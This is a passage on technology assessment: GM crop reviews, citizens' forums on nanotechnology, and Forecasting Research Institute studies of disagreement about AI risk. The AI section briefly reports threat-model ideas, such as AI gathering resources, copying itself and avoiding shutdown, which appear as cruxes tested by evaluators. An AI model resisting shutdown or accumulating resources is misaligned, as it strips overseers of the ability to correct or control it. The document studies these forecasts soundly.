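By 2016 American farmers had grown GM crops for 20 years. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 studies, heard 80 speakers and read over 700 public comments. It also published a guide showing where its report addressed points from the comments. Few of the bodies in the earlier cases had done this for their critics.

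The committee found no good evidence that the GM foods on sale were any riskier to eat than conventional ones. It compared North Americans, who had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with western Europeans, who had mostly avoided them. Rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, autism and food allergy had not diverged in a way that GM food could explain. Such a comparison could miss a small effect, and the committee criticised the design of some of the animal studies, but the comparison is still strong evidence against the health fear that did most to turn European shoppers against GM food. Mayer and Stirling had argued in 2004 that the standard allergy tests were too limited. That criticism may be fair even though the feared rise in allergies has not appeared.

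The committee found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had harmed the environment. Genes had spread from GM crops to wild relatives, as opponents predicted, but the committee knew of no case in which this had damaged the environment. However, many weeds had evolved to survive glyphosate, the weedkiller that farmers used most on GM crops, and this had become a major problem for farming. Some insects had also become resistant to crops that make their own insecticide, especially where farmers had not planted enough ordinary crops nearby to slow resistance.

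The supporters' forecasts were also only partly borne out. Insect-resistant crops had reduced insecticide use and losses to pests, and *Genetically Modified Plants in Agriculture* (2026) also reports higher yields. But the committee saw no sign in national statistics that GM crops had made American yields rise faster than before. Most of the hardier plants promised for poor countries have not arrived. The 2026 review notes that farmers still mainly grow crops with a few kinds of modification, chiefly resistance to weedkillers and insects.

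*Rethinking progress* (2025), another review, says that opponents of GM crops lack substantial scientific evidence. That is a reasonable verdict on food safety but too sweeping for the whole dispute, given the British results on beet and oilseed rape and the American experience with weeds. It is more useful to judge the concerns one at a time, as the participants in the mapping study did when they named 117 criteria, than to put GM organisms in a single row of disputed cases, as Hansen and Tickner do.

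The study's firmest ranking, organic over GM for the environment, is harder to judge. The farm-scale trials compared GM crops only with conventional ones and left out organic farming, which most participants thought best. Other research has generally found more wildlife on organic farms but lower yields, so a tonne of organic food takes more land. The ranking therefore depends on whether one counts wildlife per field or per tonne of food, and each participant had to choose between these measures, knowingly or not, when defining the criterion.

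## Anticipatory governance and the US National Citizens' Technology Forum

Researchers at Arizona State University tried to assess technologies at an earlier stage than the British mapping study, whose participants compared crops that farmers could already plant. The Arizona researchers began with products that nobody had made. In 2003 Congress had passed a law to fund nanotechnology research and called in it for citizens' panels and consensus conferences on the subject. The US National Science Foundation then funded a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at the university, and the centre's researchers called their approach anticipatory governance.

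### Foresight, engagement and integration

Barben, Fisher, Selin and Guston set out the idea in a 2008 handbook chapter. Selin, in *Negotiating Plausibility*, quotes their definition, which comes down to people imagining and criticising together what a new technology might bring, and so gaining some influence over it. The approach has three parts:

- **Foresight** means working out several ways in which a technology could develop, usually with scenarios like those in the Dutch workshops.
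- **Engagement** means asking members of the public about these possibilities while the choices are still open.
- **Integration** means sending social scientists or philosophers into laboratories to ask researchers about the choices they make in their daily work.

Barben and colleagues wanted one programme to combine all three. In the centre's largest project, laboratory scientists checked short stories about future products, and citizens then discussed them. In principle, the citizens' reactions could go back to the laboratories, where scientists can change a design without waiting for a law.

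Anticipatory governance does not require predictions. The Arizona researchers doubted that anyone could predict the effects of a technology this young, and they rejected waiting to see because of the Collingridge dilemma. *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023), a review of the field, explains that supporters of the approach treat the future as open and use descriptions of it to make people think about present choices. Several incompatible scenarios can be useful at once, which leaves room for a dissenting future that a single forecast would exclude. The drawback is that if nobody claimed a scenario would come true, later evidence cannot prove it wrong and can test only the concerns people raised about it.

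### NanoFutures and the test of plausibility

Selin's project, NanoFutures, started with ten technical descriptions based on claims in scientific papers, popular science and science fiction. The team wrote them in the style of sales literature and left out politics, economics and ethics, so that readers would raise those subjects themselves. Selin calls the results "scenes", because a scenario normally has a plot. Six went to the citizens' forum:

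- replacement organs made with a tissue printer
- a brain chip that loads information while its owner rests
- a system that sequences DNA in sewage and can trace individuals
- a home device that detects disease before symptoms appear
- a prison without bars, where drugs already inside an inmate's body become active if the inmate crosses a boundary
- bionic eyes with zoom and night vision

The team first took the scenes to scientists at Arizona State and asked whether each device was possible within current understanding, and whether there was a better way to get the same result. The scientists often replied that nobody was doing such work. The facilitator would then ask whether the device would work if researchers overcame one particular obstacle. The scientists also drew up a roadmap of the research still needed, with estimated dates, and suggested search terms, which Georgia Tech used to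 look for related work in 4,700 publications.

Most scenes needed only small changes. A senior scientist approved the sewage scene, saying "yes, that is exactly how it would work". The single brain chip became a network of chips because nobody knew where memory works in the brain. The team dropped a scene about tattoos that people could rearrange with magnets after an engineer showed with equations that a magnet strong enough to move the ink would pull it out of the skin. The engineer then worked out how to make a removable tattoo.

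The test worked well on the tattoo because the physics of magnets is settled. Testing also helps people who worry about a device's social effects, since a scientist can no longer end the discussion by calling the device impossible. This was Selin's main reason for testing the scenes.

But the same test can exclude the futures that dissenters envision. Specialists judge whether a story fits what they know, and some dissenters think that knowledge is wrong. If geneticists had vetted scenes for INRA's working group in 2002, they would probably have removed any scene in which genes passed between a vine's rootstock and its scion, and the growers would have lost the chance to raise a serious question.

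Sceptics about a technology have a different problem, because every scene describes a product that works. None suits a person who expects the product to fail or to be pointless, like the Dutch participant who thought existing tests could do the job of complex chips. Recruitment probably made this worse. Selin had trouble persuading scientists to take part, and most of those who agreed already knew the centre or had worked on science policy. Selin admits that choosing one scene over another steers the conversation. A website that opened in May 2008 let visitors criticise the scenes and write their own, but the forum was over by then.

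The scenes left out what happens to people with bionic eyes when the manufacturer abandons the device. In reality, an American company, Second Sight, sold a retinal implant that gave some blind people partial sight. It stopped making the implant in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the next year, which left more than 350 people with a device that nobody would maintain. An engineer checking whether an artificial eye could work would have no reason to raise this problem.

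### The forum of March 2008

Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, describe the forum as a Danish consensus conference adapted to a country too large for one meeting. It took place in March 2008 at six sites: Durham, New Hampshire; Atlanta; Madison; Golden, Colorado; Tempe, Arizona; and Berkeley. More than 350 people answered advertisements, 85 came to the first meeting, and 74 finished and received $500 each.

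The panellists read a background document of about 60 pages that included the six scenes. Each site's panel met for a weekend, and then all six panels joined nine two-hour online sessions over the following weeks, in which they typed questions to five academics. After a second weekend each panel wrote its own consensus report, and nobody tried to merge the six reports.

The advantage of this design over the Danish one, with its single panel, is that comparing six panels with the same briefing can help show how much the result depends on who took part. The panels were not independent, though, since they had spent up to 18 hours online together.

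The organisers barred people who worked for a business involved in the technology and active members of any advocacy group that had taken a public position on it. Powell, Colin and colleagues (2010), in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?*, found that 14 employees of such businesses took part anyway, but only one such advocate. Conservatives made up 14% of the panellists and 36% of the country. Some of the best-known objections to human enhancement came from conservatives such as Leon Kass, who had chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, so the panels probably underrepresented people inclined to share those objections.

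### How opinions changed

The panellists filled in a questionnaire before and after the forum. The table combines results from Hamlett and colleagues with those from *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011).

| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of using nanotechnology for enhancement exceed the benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Risks and benefits are equal | 16% | 23% |
| Benefits exceed the risks | 23% | 46% |
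| No opinion on risks and benefits | 55% | 3% |
| We should avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development | 39% | 53% |
| Opposed to bionic eyes with zoom | 14% | 36% |
| Opposed to brain implants that load information during sleep | 27% | 40% |
| Opposed to drugs that stop prisoners escaping | 41% | 51% |
| Opposed to implants that detect disease early | 1% | 3% |

More than half of the panellists had no opinion about risks and benefits at first, and almost all of them formed one, so both the group that saw greater benefits and the group that saw greater risks grew. Among people with an opinion, about half thought the benefits were greater both before and after the forum, but the share who thought the risks were greater rose from about 13% (about 5 people) to about 29% (about 19 people).

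The forum had no comparison group, and 85 people answered the first questionnaire but only about 70 answered the second, so the figures are rough. The panellists' average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3, but Cobb found that these scores did not explain who changed their mind.

Cobb also checked whether panellists had drifted towards the majority in their group, which should have narrowed the spread of opinion within each panel. On risks and benefits, the spread grew at five of the six sites, and Cobb concludes that social pressure did not cause the changes.

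The direction each site moved is less certain. Cobb's averages show the Madison panel moving towards risk, but Powell and colleagues' counts show it moving towards benefit, so one set may have its columns reversed. On the counts, only one of the 14 Madison panellists ended up thinking the risks exceeded the benefits, compared with a third of panellists elsewhere. The Madison panel was unusually well educated, and three of its members worked in related fields.

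### Six unanimous reports

Hamlett and colleagues sorted the recommendations in the six reports into twelve themes and counted the sites that raised each one.

| Sites | Themes |
|---|---|
| 6 | Effective regulation; keeping the public informed |
| 5 | Fair access; treating disease before funding enhancement; safety monitoring; public and private investment to maximise the benefits |
| 4 | A formal role for ethics; privacy; health insurance |
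| 3 | Military or terrorist use; environmental harm; the right to refuse enhancement |

The national summary, which most officials would read, leaves out concerns raised by fewer than three panels, though these appear in the panels' own reports. The summary also does not name the sites behind each theme. It does record one difference over remedies, with some panels wanting a new regulatory agency and others a stronger Food and Drug Administration. A panel that left out environmental harm may have disagreed that it was a problem, or may have run out of time.

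Unlike the Danish Board of Technology, the organisers counted individual dissent. In the final questionnaire, 81.2% of panellists endorsed almost every major point in their group's report, 15.9% objected to a few and 2.9% objected to many. These percentages are consistent with 69 responses, which would mean that 11 panellists objected to a few points and two to many. The summary does not include their objections or reasons.

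The twelve themes also omit two views that many panellists held. By the end, more than half thought that society should avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development, and more than a quarter thought that the risks of enhancement exceeded the benefits. The nearest themes are the priority for treating disease and the right to refuse enhancement, while five panels asked for investment to maximise the benefits. A sceptic could have accepted this as a reasonable compromise, and most panellists did say that their report reflected their preferences. But an official who read only the summary would not have known how many sceptics there were. The organisers could have collected the objectors' reasons by adding one question to their existing questionnaire.

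Drawing on interviews, Powell, Delborne and Colin report in *Beyond Engagement Exercises* (2011) that most panellists enjoyed the forum and did not feel that anyone had dominated it, though there were sometimes underlying tensions. Most strongly criticised the online sessions, which they found chaotic and which left some of their main questions unanswered.

### No official had to reply

Recruits were told that the forum would produce recommendations for policymakers, but it had no formal link to any policymaker, according to *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*. On 9 March 2009 researchers briefed the nanotechnology caucus in Congress and handed out summaries. Some Colorado panellists wrote an open letter asking their members of Congress to listen to the recommendations. Neither the briefing nor the letter seems to have drawn a reply.

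Congress had asked for citizens' panels in the 2003 law but did not require anyone to respond to them. INRA had at least promised a written explanation, which was a small commitment. The panellists noticed that no one had to respond. After the forum they felt more able to take part in politics but were slightly less likely to believe that officials cared what they thought. One Madison panellist expected the report to influence only research on consensus groups.

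### The dispute over speculative futures

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher in Darmstadt, Germany, objected to this kind of exercise in his 2007 article *If and Then*. He argued that people who begin with "if this became possible" soon treat it as something society must deal with now, and that this diverts scarce ethical attention from present problems to remote possibilities.

Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, later gave the example of fracking, an old idea that he thinks surprised policymakers and technology assessors because they were watching the newest technologies. He accepts preparing for accidents of a known kind, such as an aeroplane hitting a nuclear plant. But he argues that people today cannot judge a world transformed by a technology on behalf of its inhabitants, whose values would have changed along with their devices. He would rather treat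 a scenario as a proposal and ask whether we want it, not how plausible it is.

Selin accepts part of the criticism, agreeing that toxicity, fairness and access can often be discussed more meaningfully as present problems. But technologies are easier to change early on, and Selin thinks people may also talk more openly about a distant future than about who gets this year's funding. In a 2013 passage that Nordmann quotes, Guston warned that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help to perpetuate present injustices. Guston sees imagining the future as a use of our freedom, while Nordmann sees preparing for it as a concession that technology will decide what happens.

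The forum gives each of them some support. Panellists who had read about brain chips and prisons without bars wrote mostly about regulation, access and insurance, so the stories did not distract them from ordinary politics. But the organisers had chosen enhancement as the subject when nanotechnology posed a more immediate danger to people who make and handle carbon nanotubes. A study published two months after the forum found that nanotubes affected mice much as asbestos does. Only three of the six panels mentioned environmental harm, the theme that included toxicity.

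Nordmann's example of a pointless worry has become a practical concern. He thought it incoherent to anticipate how mind-reading technology would affect privacy, since such technology was not part of our world. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were listening to, although this took many hours of scanning and the person's cooperation. Chile changed its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and Colorado passed a law on neural data in 2024. The sewage scene also looks less fanciful now. In 2023 researchers in Florida studying sea turtles found human DNA in their water and sand samples, some of it good enough to reveal mutations linked to disease.

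Nordmann's proposal is still useful to dissenters, because an objection to what a technology is for does not depend on whether it will work. Someone can find the prison without bars cruel without knowing whether it is feasible. *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* examined 17 exercises in anticipation and found that most explored a technology's impacts, while only five explicitly questioned its purposes. A plausibility test makes sense for claims about what a device can do, but the organisers should still publish the rejected scenes with the reasons, as Selin did with the tattoo, so that dissenters can contest the decision.

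### From Arizona to the OECD

The approach entered official policy in 2024 with the *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that advises governments on policy. The OECD's summary lists five elements: building values into innovation, foresight and technology assessment, engaging stakeholders and society, adaptable regulation, and international cooperation. Foresight and engagement come from the Arizona list, and building in values is close to integration.

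The summary does not cover what to do when the people consulted disagree. A government could carry out the engagement element with a forum like the one in 2008, which left 13 objectors' reasons out of its summary and did not require anyone to reply.

Some recent work on public engagement pays more attention to disagreement. In *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development*, Verma, Snyder and colleagues (2026) treat opposition to a fusion plant as a difference between a community and the developers over values, norms or design. The distinction matters because a new design may settle a dispute about design but won't settle one about values. They also note that developers rarely have to state their own values. The 2008 forum had its panellists fill in long questionnaires about their opinions and hopes, but did not ask the same of the scientists who had vetted the scenes.

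## Forecasters who disagree about AI risk

The Arizona researchers wrote their scenes to start a discussion, not to predict anything, so nobody can check later who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, asks people who disagree about a risk to make forecasts that others can check. Each participant gives a probability, explains it, and forecasts nearer events that might change it. The institute did this for AI in a large tournament in 2022 and in a smaller study in 2023.

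### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. It had 169 participants, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events, usually political ones, up to about two years ahead.

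The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. Next the institute merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and finally each merged team read what another had written. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, so the institute also rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

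The median estimates for 2100 were far apart, and furthest apart on AI.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Any cause kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Any cause leads to human extinction | 6% | 1% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They would find this puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they won't face an embarrassing result for decades. They also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future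 but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

A more charitable explanation for the difference between distant and near forecasts is that someone who expects the danger to come from AI far more capable than today's has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024. The overestimate of other people's worry is harder to excuse, though it could arise because worried people mostly talk to one another.

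Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one doubted that they had ever changed anyone's mind in a comment thread. Another said feedback usually took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the question. The team had been "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames".

Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the most committed. The experts were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters), and many in that movement regard AI as one of the main threats to humanity. The expert median therefore can't represent the views of AI researchers in general.

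The smallest figures deserve particular caution. The institute also surveyed the public, and respondents who answered in odds, such as one in a million, estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, but the tournament did not test this.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

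Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. The institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, to find what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical" participants worked on it for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

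The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

The two groups were equal in size, so neither view had the advantage of a majority, unlike in the meetings where a single objector faced a committee. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics also had extra reading on the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts.

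Participants argued on a private forum and met a member of the other group on a video call every two weeks. On each call they had to summarise the other person's view and then look together for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

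| Median risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical participants | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still nearly 170 times at the end. Even this small shift had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were starting to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4.

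### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The simplest was that the two groups had not listened to or understood each other. The evidence is moderately against this, since both groups could list the other side's best arguments in similar terms to those the other side used. The sceptics, for example, explained that AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. However, being able to summarise an argument is fairly weak evidence of understanding it. Three concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptical group, and some on both sides still felt misunderstood.

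The groups expected different things to happen by 2030, but waiting to see who was right would leave most of their disagreement about 2100 unresolved. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that a question about evidence of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would resolve "yes" by 2030, against 1% for the median sceptic.

The best-supported explanation was that the two groups disagreed about the longer term. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the concerned group put the probability at 88%, the sceptics at 90%). But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought that AI was less likely to develop goals dangerous to people, that it would be harder for AI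 to kill everyone, and that society was more likely to respond well.

Over 1,000 years, the two groups gave similar forecasts. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that AI would cause at least one of a set of very bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. This agreement is easy to overstate, because a 30% risk spread evenly over ten centuries is about 3% per century, and a government would plan for that quite differently from a 20% risk before 2100. Nobody alive now will be able to check the 1,000-year forecasts.

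The last explanation was a difference in outlook that went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and to distrust arguments with many steps and no real-life example. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theory. This could explain why the exchange changed so few minds, because each side had reasons to discount the kind of evidence the other relied on.

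### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four into questions that participants worked on for about an hour.

Some events would change a person's mind completely but are so unlikely that it makes no sense to wait for them. The score therefore takes into account both how much an answer would change someone's estimate and how likely that answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a concerned participant whose estimates are these:

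- The risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 is 25%.
- The crux event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030.
- If it happens, the risk falls to 6.2%.
- If it does not happen, the risk rises to 29.7%.

These numbers have to fit together, because today's estimate must equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by their chances:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The next step is to measure how uncertain the person is before and after learning the answer. For a probability p, the usual measure in information theory is

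uncertainty = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty in a forecast can be measured by its entropy, which is 1 bit when the probability of catastrophe is 50% and 0 when the forecaster is sure either way. At 25% it is 0.811. Suppose a forecaster at 25% also gives a 20% chance to another event that bears on the risk. If that event happens, the entropy of the catastrophe forecast drops to 0.335, and if not, it rises to 0.878. The expected entropy after learning the answer is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769, so the answer would remove an average of 0.042 of the original 0.811, or about 5%. Learning whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

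Half of the concerned participants had at least one question that scored about this well for them, and half of the sceptics had one that scored about 9.5% or better. The sceptics could not expect their estimates to move far in absolute terms. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% today cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

To find a question that was a crux for two people, the institute calculated how much closer their estimates would be, on average, once they knew its answer. The best question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, knowing the answer would narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to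 21.48.

The table shows why even this crux does so little. It gives each group's median estimates for six of the events.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk by 2100 if it happens (concerned) | Risk by 2100 if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
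| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Governments require tests of AI models before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

If testers found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold but remain 24 percentage points below the median concerned participant's. Whether testers find these abilities would still be a useful test, because the two groups disagree so much about how likely that is.

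Some of the most informative questions for each group were about whether people they respected would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because such a change would signal surprising new evidence than because participants want to agree with their friends. Either way, it makes an awkward crux, because the sceptics would be waiting for superforecasters to change their minds when most of the sceptics were superforecasters themselves.

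The two groups might also read the same event differently. A worried person who hears that an AI resisted being shut down may imagine it holding off a government, while a sceptic may imagine a laboratory test that barely met the wording. The institute also did not ask how people would react if several of the events happened together. It tried another way of finding informative questions in a separate project, *Conditional Trees*, in which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 questions.

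### How the short-term forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had done so by more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
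|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four failures stem from the same improvement in language models, so they are not independent. On climate technology, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

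Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. This is a good argument for combining forecasts when everyone is answering the same question and the answer will become known. It doesn't apply to the British mapping study, whose participants judged GM crops by different criteria.

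The institute also found practically no relationship between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about the long term. Neither sceptics nor worried experts can therefore cite a better record as a reason to trust their estimates of AI risk. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a weak relationship, and another batch will resolve in 2030.

The institute now also runs LEAP, a standing panel that makes repeated forecasts about AI. Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined it in August 2025, compared its forecasts with events. Almost everyone had been too slow, as Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, shows:

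- **Maths.** Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. It reached 94% in September.
- **Programming.** Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming problems, was 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average. AI scored 53% a year early.
- **Length of tasks.** Most of the panel thought that by the end of 2026, AI would manage software tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. It did so in April.
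- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They were earning $100 billion by July.

Most forecasters rightly expected AI to have had little effect on economic growth and employment so far. Company leaders were a little too optimistic about AI itself, but Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have made good forecasts.

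Todd was scoring a debate in which he had taken part, and he admits that both of his clear misses on the panel were much too slow. But the institute's own scoring points the same way, as does the record of a forecast that many people considered extreme. *AI 2027*, a dissenting scenario published in 2025, gave dates and numbers for AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed it described, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. The part in which AI becomes dangerous remains untested.

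### A crux that came up early

One of the 2030 events in the table, "AI solving novel math problems", has in substance already happened. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. It also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million reward. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for a feat of this kind was about 2054, and Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The formal result depends on the institute's exact wording, but almost any reading of the phrase would count the event as having happened.

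The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did. By the participants' 2023 estimates, it should hardly change anyone's view of the risk. If it happened, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried.

This shows one advantage of writing cruxes down. The sceptics said in advance that the mathematics would not matter to them, so a sceptic who is unmoved by it in 2026 is not changing the terms of the argument. But they were predicting their reaction to that event alone, and progress has been faster on nearly every measure. That is directly relevant to their starting assumption that the world changes slowly. It is much less relevant to whether AI will have dangerous goals or could kill everyone, so sceptics have good reason to bring forward their dates and a weaker reason to raise their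 estimates of the risk by the same proportion.

The best shared crux could resolve "yes" as soon as the dangerous abilities are found, but it can't resolve "no" until 2030 is over.

### Who took part, and which harms counted

The 2023 study records disagreement better than any of the lay panels or workshops. It gives each participant's forecast at the start and at the end, with the reasons for any change. The institute published the forecasts under aliases, along with the code for its calculations, in an online repository called *adversarial-collab*. The individual forecasts show that one concerned participant finished at 2.4%, close to the most worried sceptic at 2%, which the medians conceal. Each side named cruxes, events that would change its mind, so later evidence can count for or against its view. This also makes cruxes useful to somebody deciding whether to release a model.

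The selection of participants was narrower. The sceptics had all taken part in a forecasting tournament about existential risk, and the institute chose them partly because they were collaborative. They thought the risk was low, but they accepted that it was a question worth asking. Critics who call existential risk a distraction had no group of their own. Mayer and Stirling's complaint about who chooses the questions applies here too.

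The definition of catastrophe also excluded mass unemployment, surveillance and an accident that killed a million people. It excluded a future in which AI held all the power and people lived on comfortably without any say, a possibility that worries many of the concerned. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024). Greenblatt thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and called the focus on it "confusing and possibly misleading". Rosenberg and colleagues did ask about the death of more than 60% of humanity before 2100, and the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%, so lowering the number of deaths required does not close the gap. The 1,000-year survey came nearer to Greenblatt's concern by including low well-being, and on that survey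 the groups nearly agreed.

No official had promised to read the results or respond to them. Several sceptics wrote that they saw cause for worry, but an official who read the medians could easily conclude otherwise. One sceptic called a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The study asked participants for probabilities, not policies, so it can't show how many of the others would have agreed.

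## A Policy Delphi and official scenarios for AI governance

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for events that would change people's minds about AI risk. Other disagreements about AI, such as how much say citizens should have over it, are partly about values, and no event by 2030 will settle them. The Policy Delphi is a survey method for such questions, but governments more often commission scenarios.

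### From the Delphi survey to the Policy Delphi

Researchers at RAND devised the Delphi survey in the 1950s to get one forecast from a group of experts without having them meet. Each expert fills in a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, often the median and the spread, and ask whether they want to revise their answers. After two or more rounds the answers are usually closer together, and the organisers report the result as the group's judgement.

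Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague. But experts may move towards the median because they are tired or unsure, and the final figures look the same whether they learned something or gave in. In some versions, only experts far from the median have to explain their answers, so holding a minority view of risk takes more effort than holding a common one.

In 1970 the American researcher Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi for questions with no single correct answer. It keeps the Delphi method's anonymity and repeated rounds but looks for the strongest opposing positions and the reasons behind them. Participants typically rate a proposal's desirability and feasibility separately, and later rounds present each side's reasons to the other. Turoff thought a decision-maker wants an informed group to set out the options, not to make the decision. Multicriteria mapping has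 a similar aim, but its participants usually don't respond to one another.

### Twenty-nine experts on European AI governance

In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues report a Policy Delphi on how the European Union should govern AI. Most of them work at Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank. They tested their questions at a round table in Brussels in October 2023, and in April 2024 invited 203 people with a record in digital or AI policy to take part.

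| Respondents | Round 1 (April to May 2024) | Round 2 (May to June 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 6 |
| Campaign groups and think tanks | 7 | 7 |
| Officials and others from the European Commission and Parliament | 5 | 5 |
| Industry | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 19 |

In all, 29 people took part, about one in seven of those invited, and only 12 of them answered both rounds. The first round had 18 items. Eight were statements about the future, which respondents rated from 1 to 5 for probability and again for desirability. In others they ranked issues, and they could give reasons for every answer. The second round had 12 items, mostly on how important particular measures were and whether the EU should adopt them.

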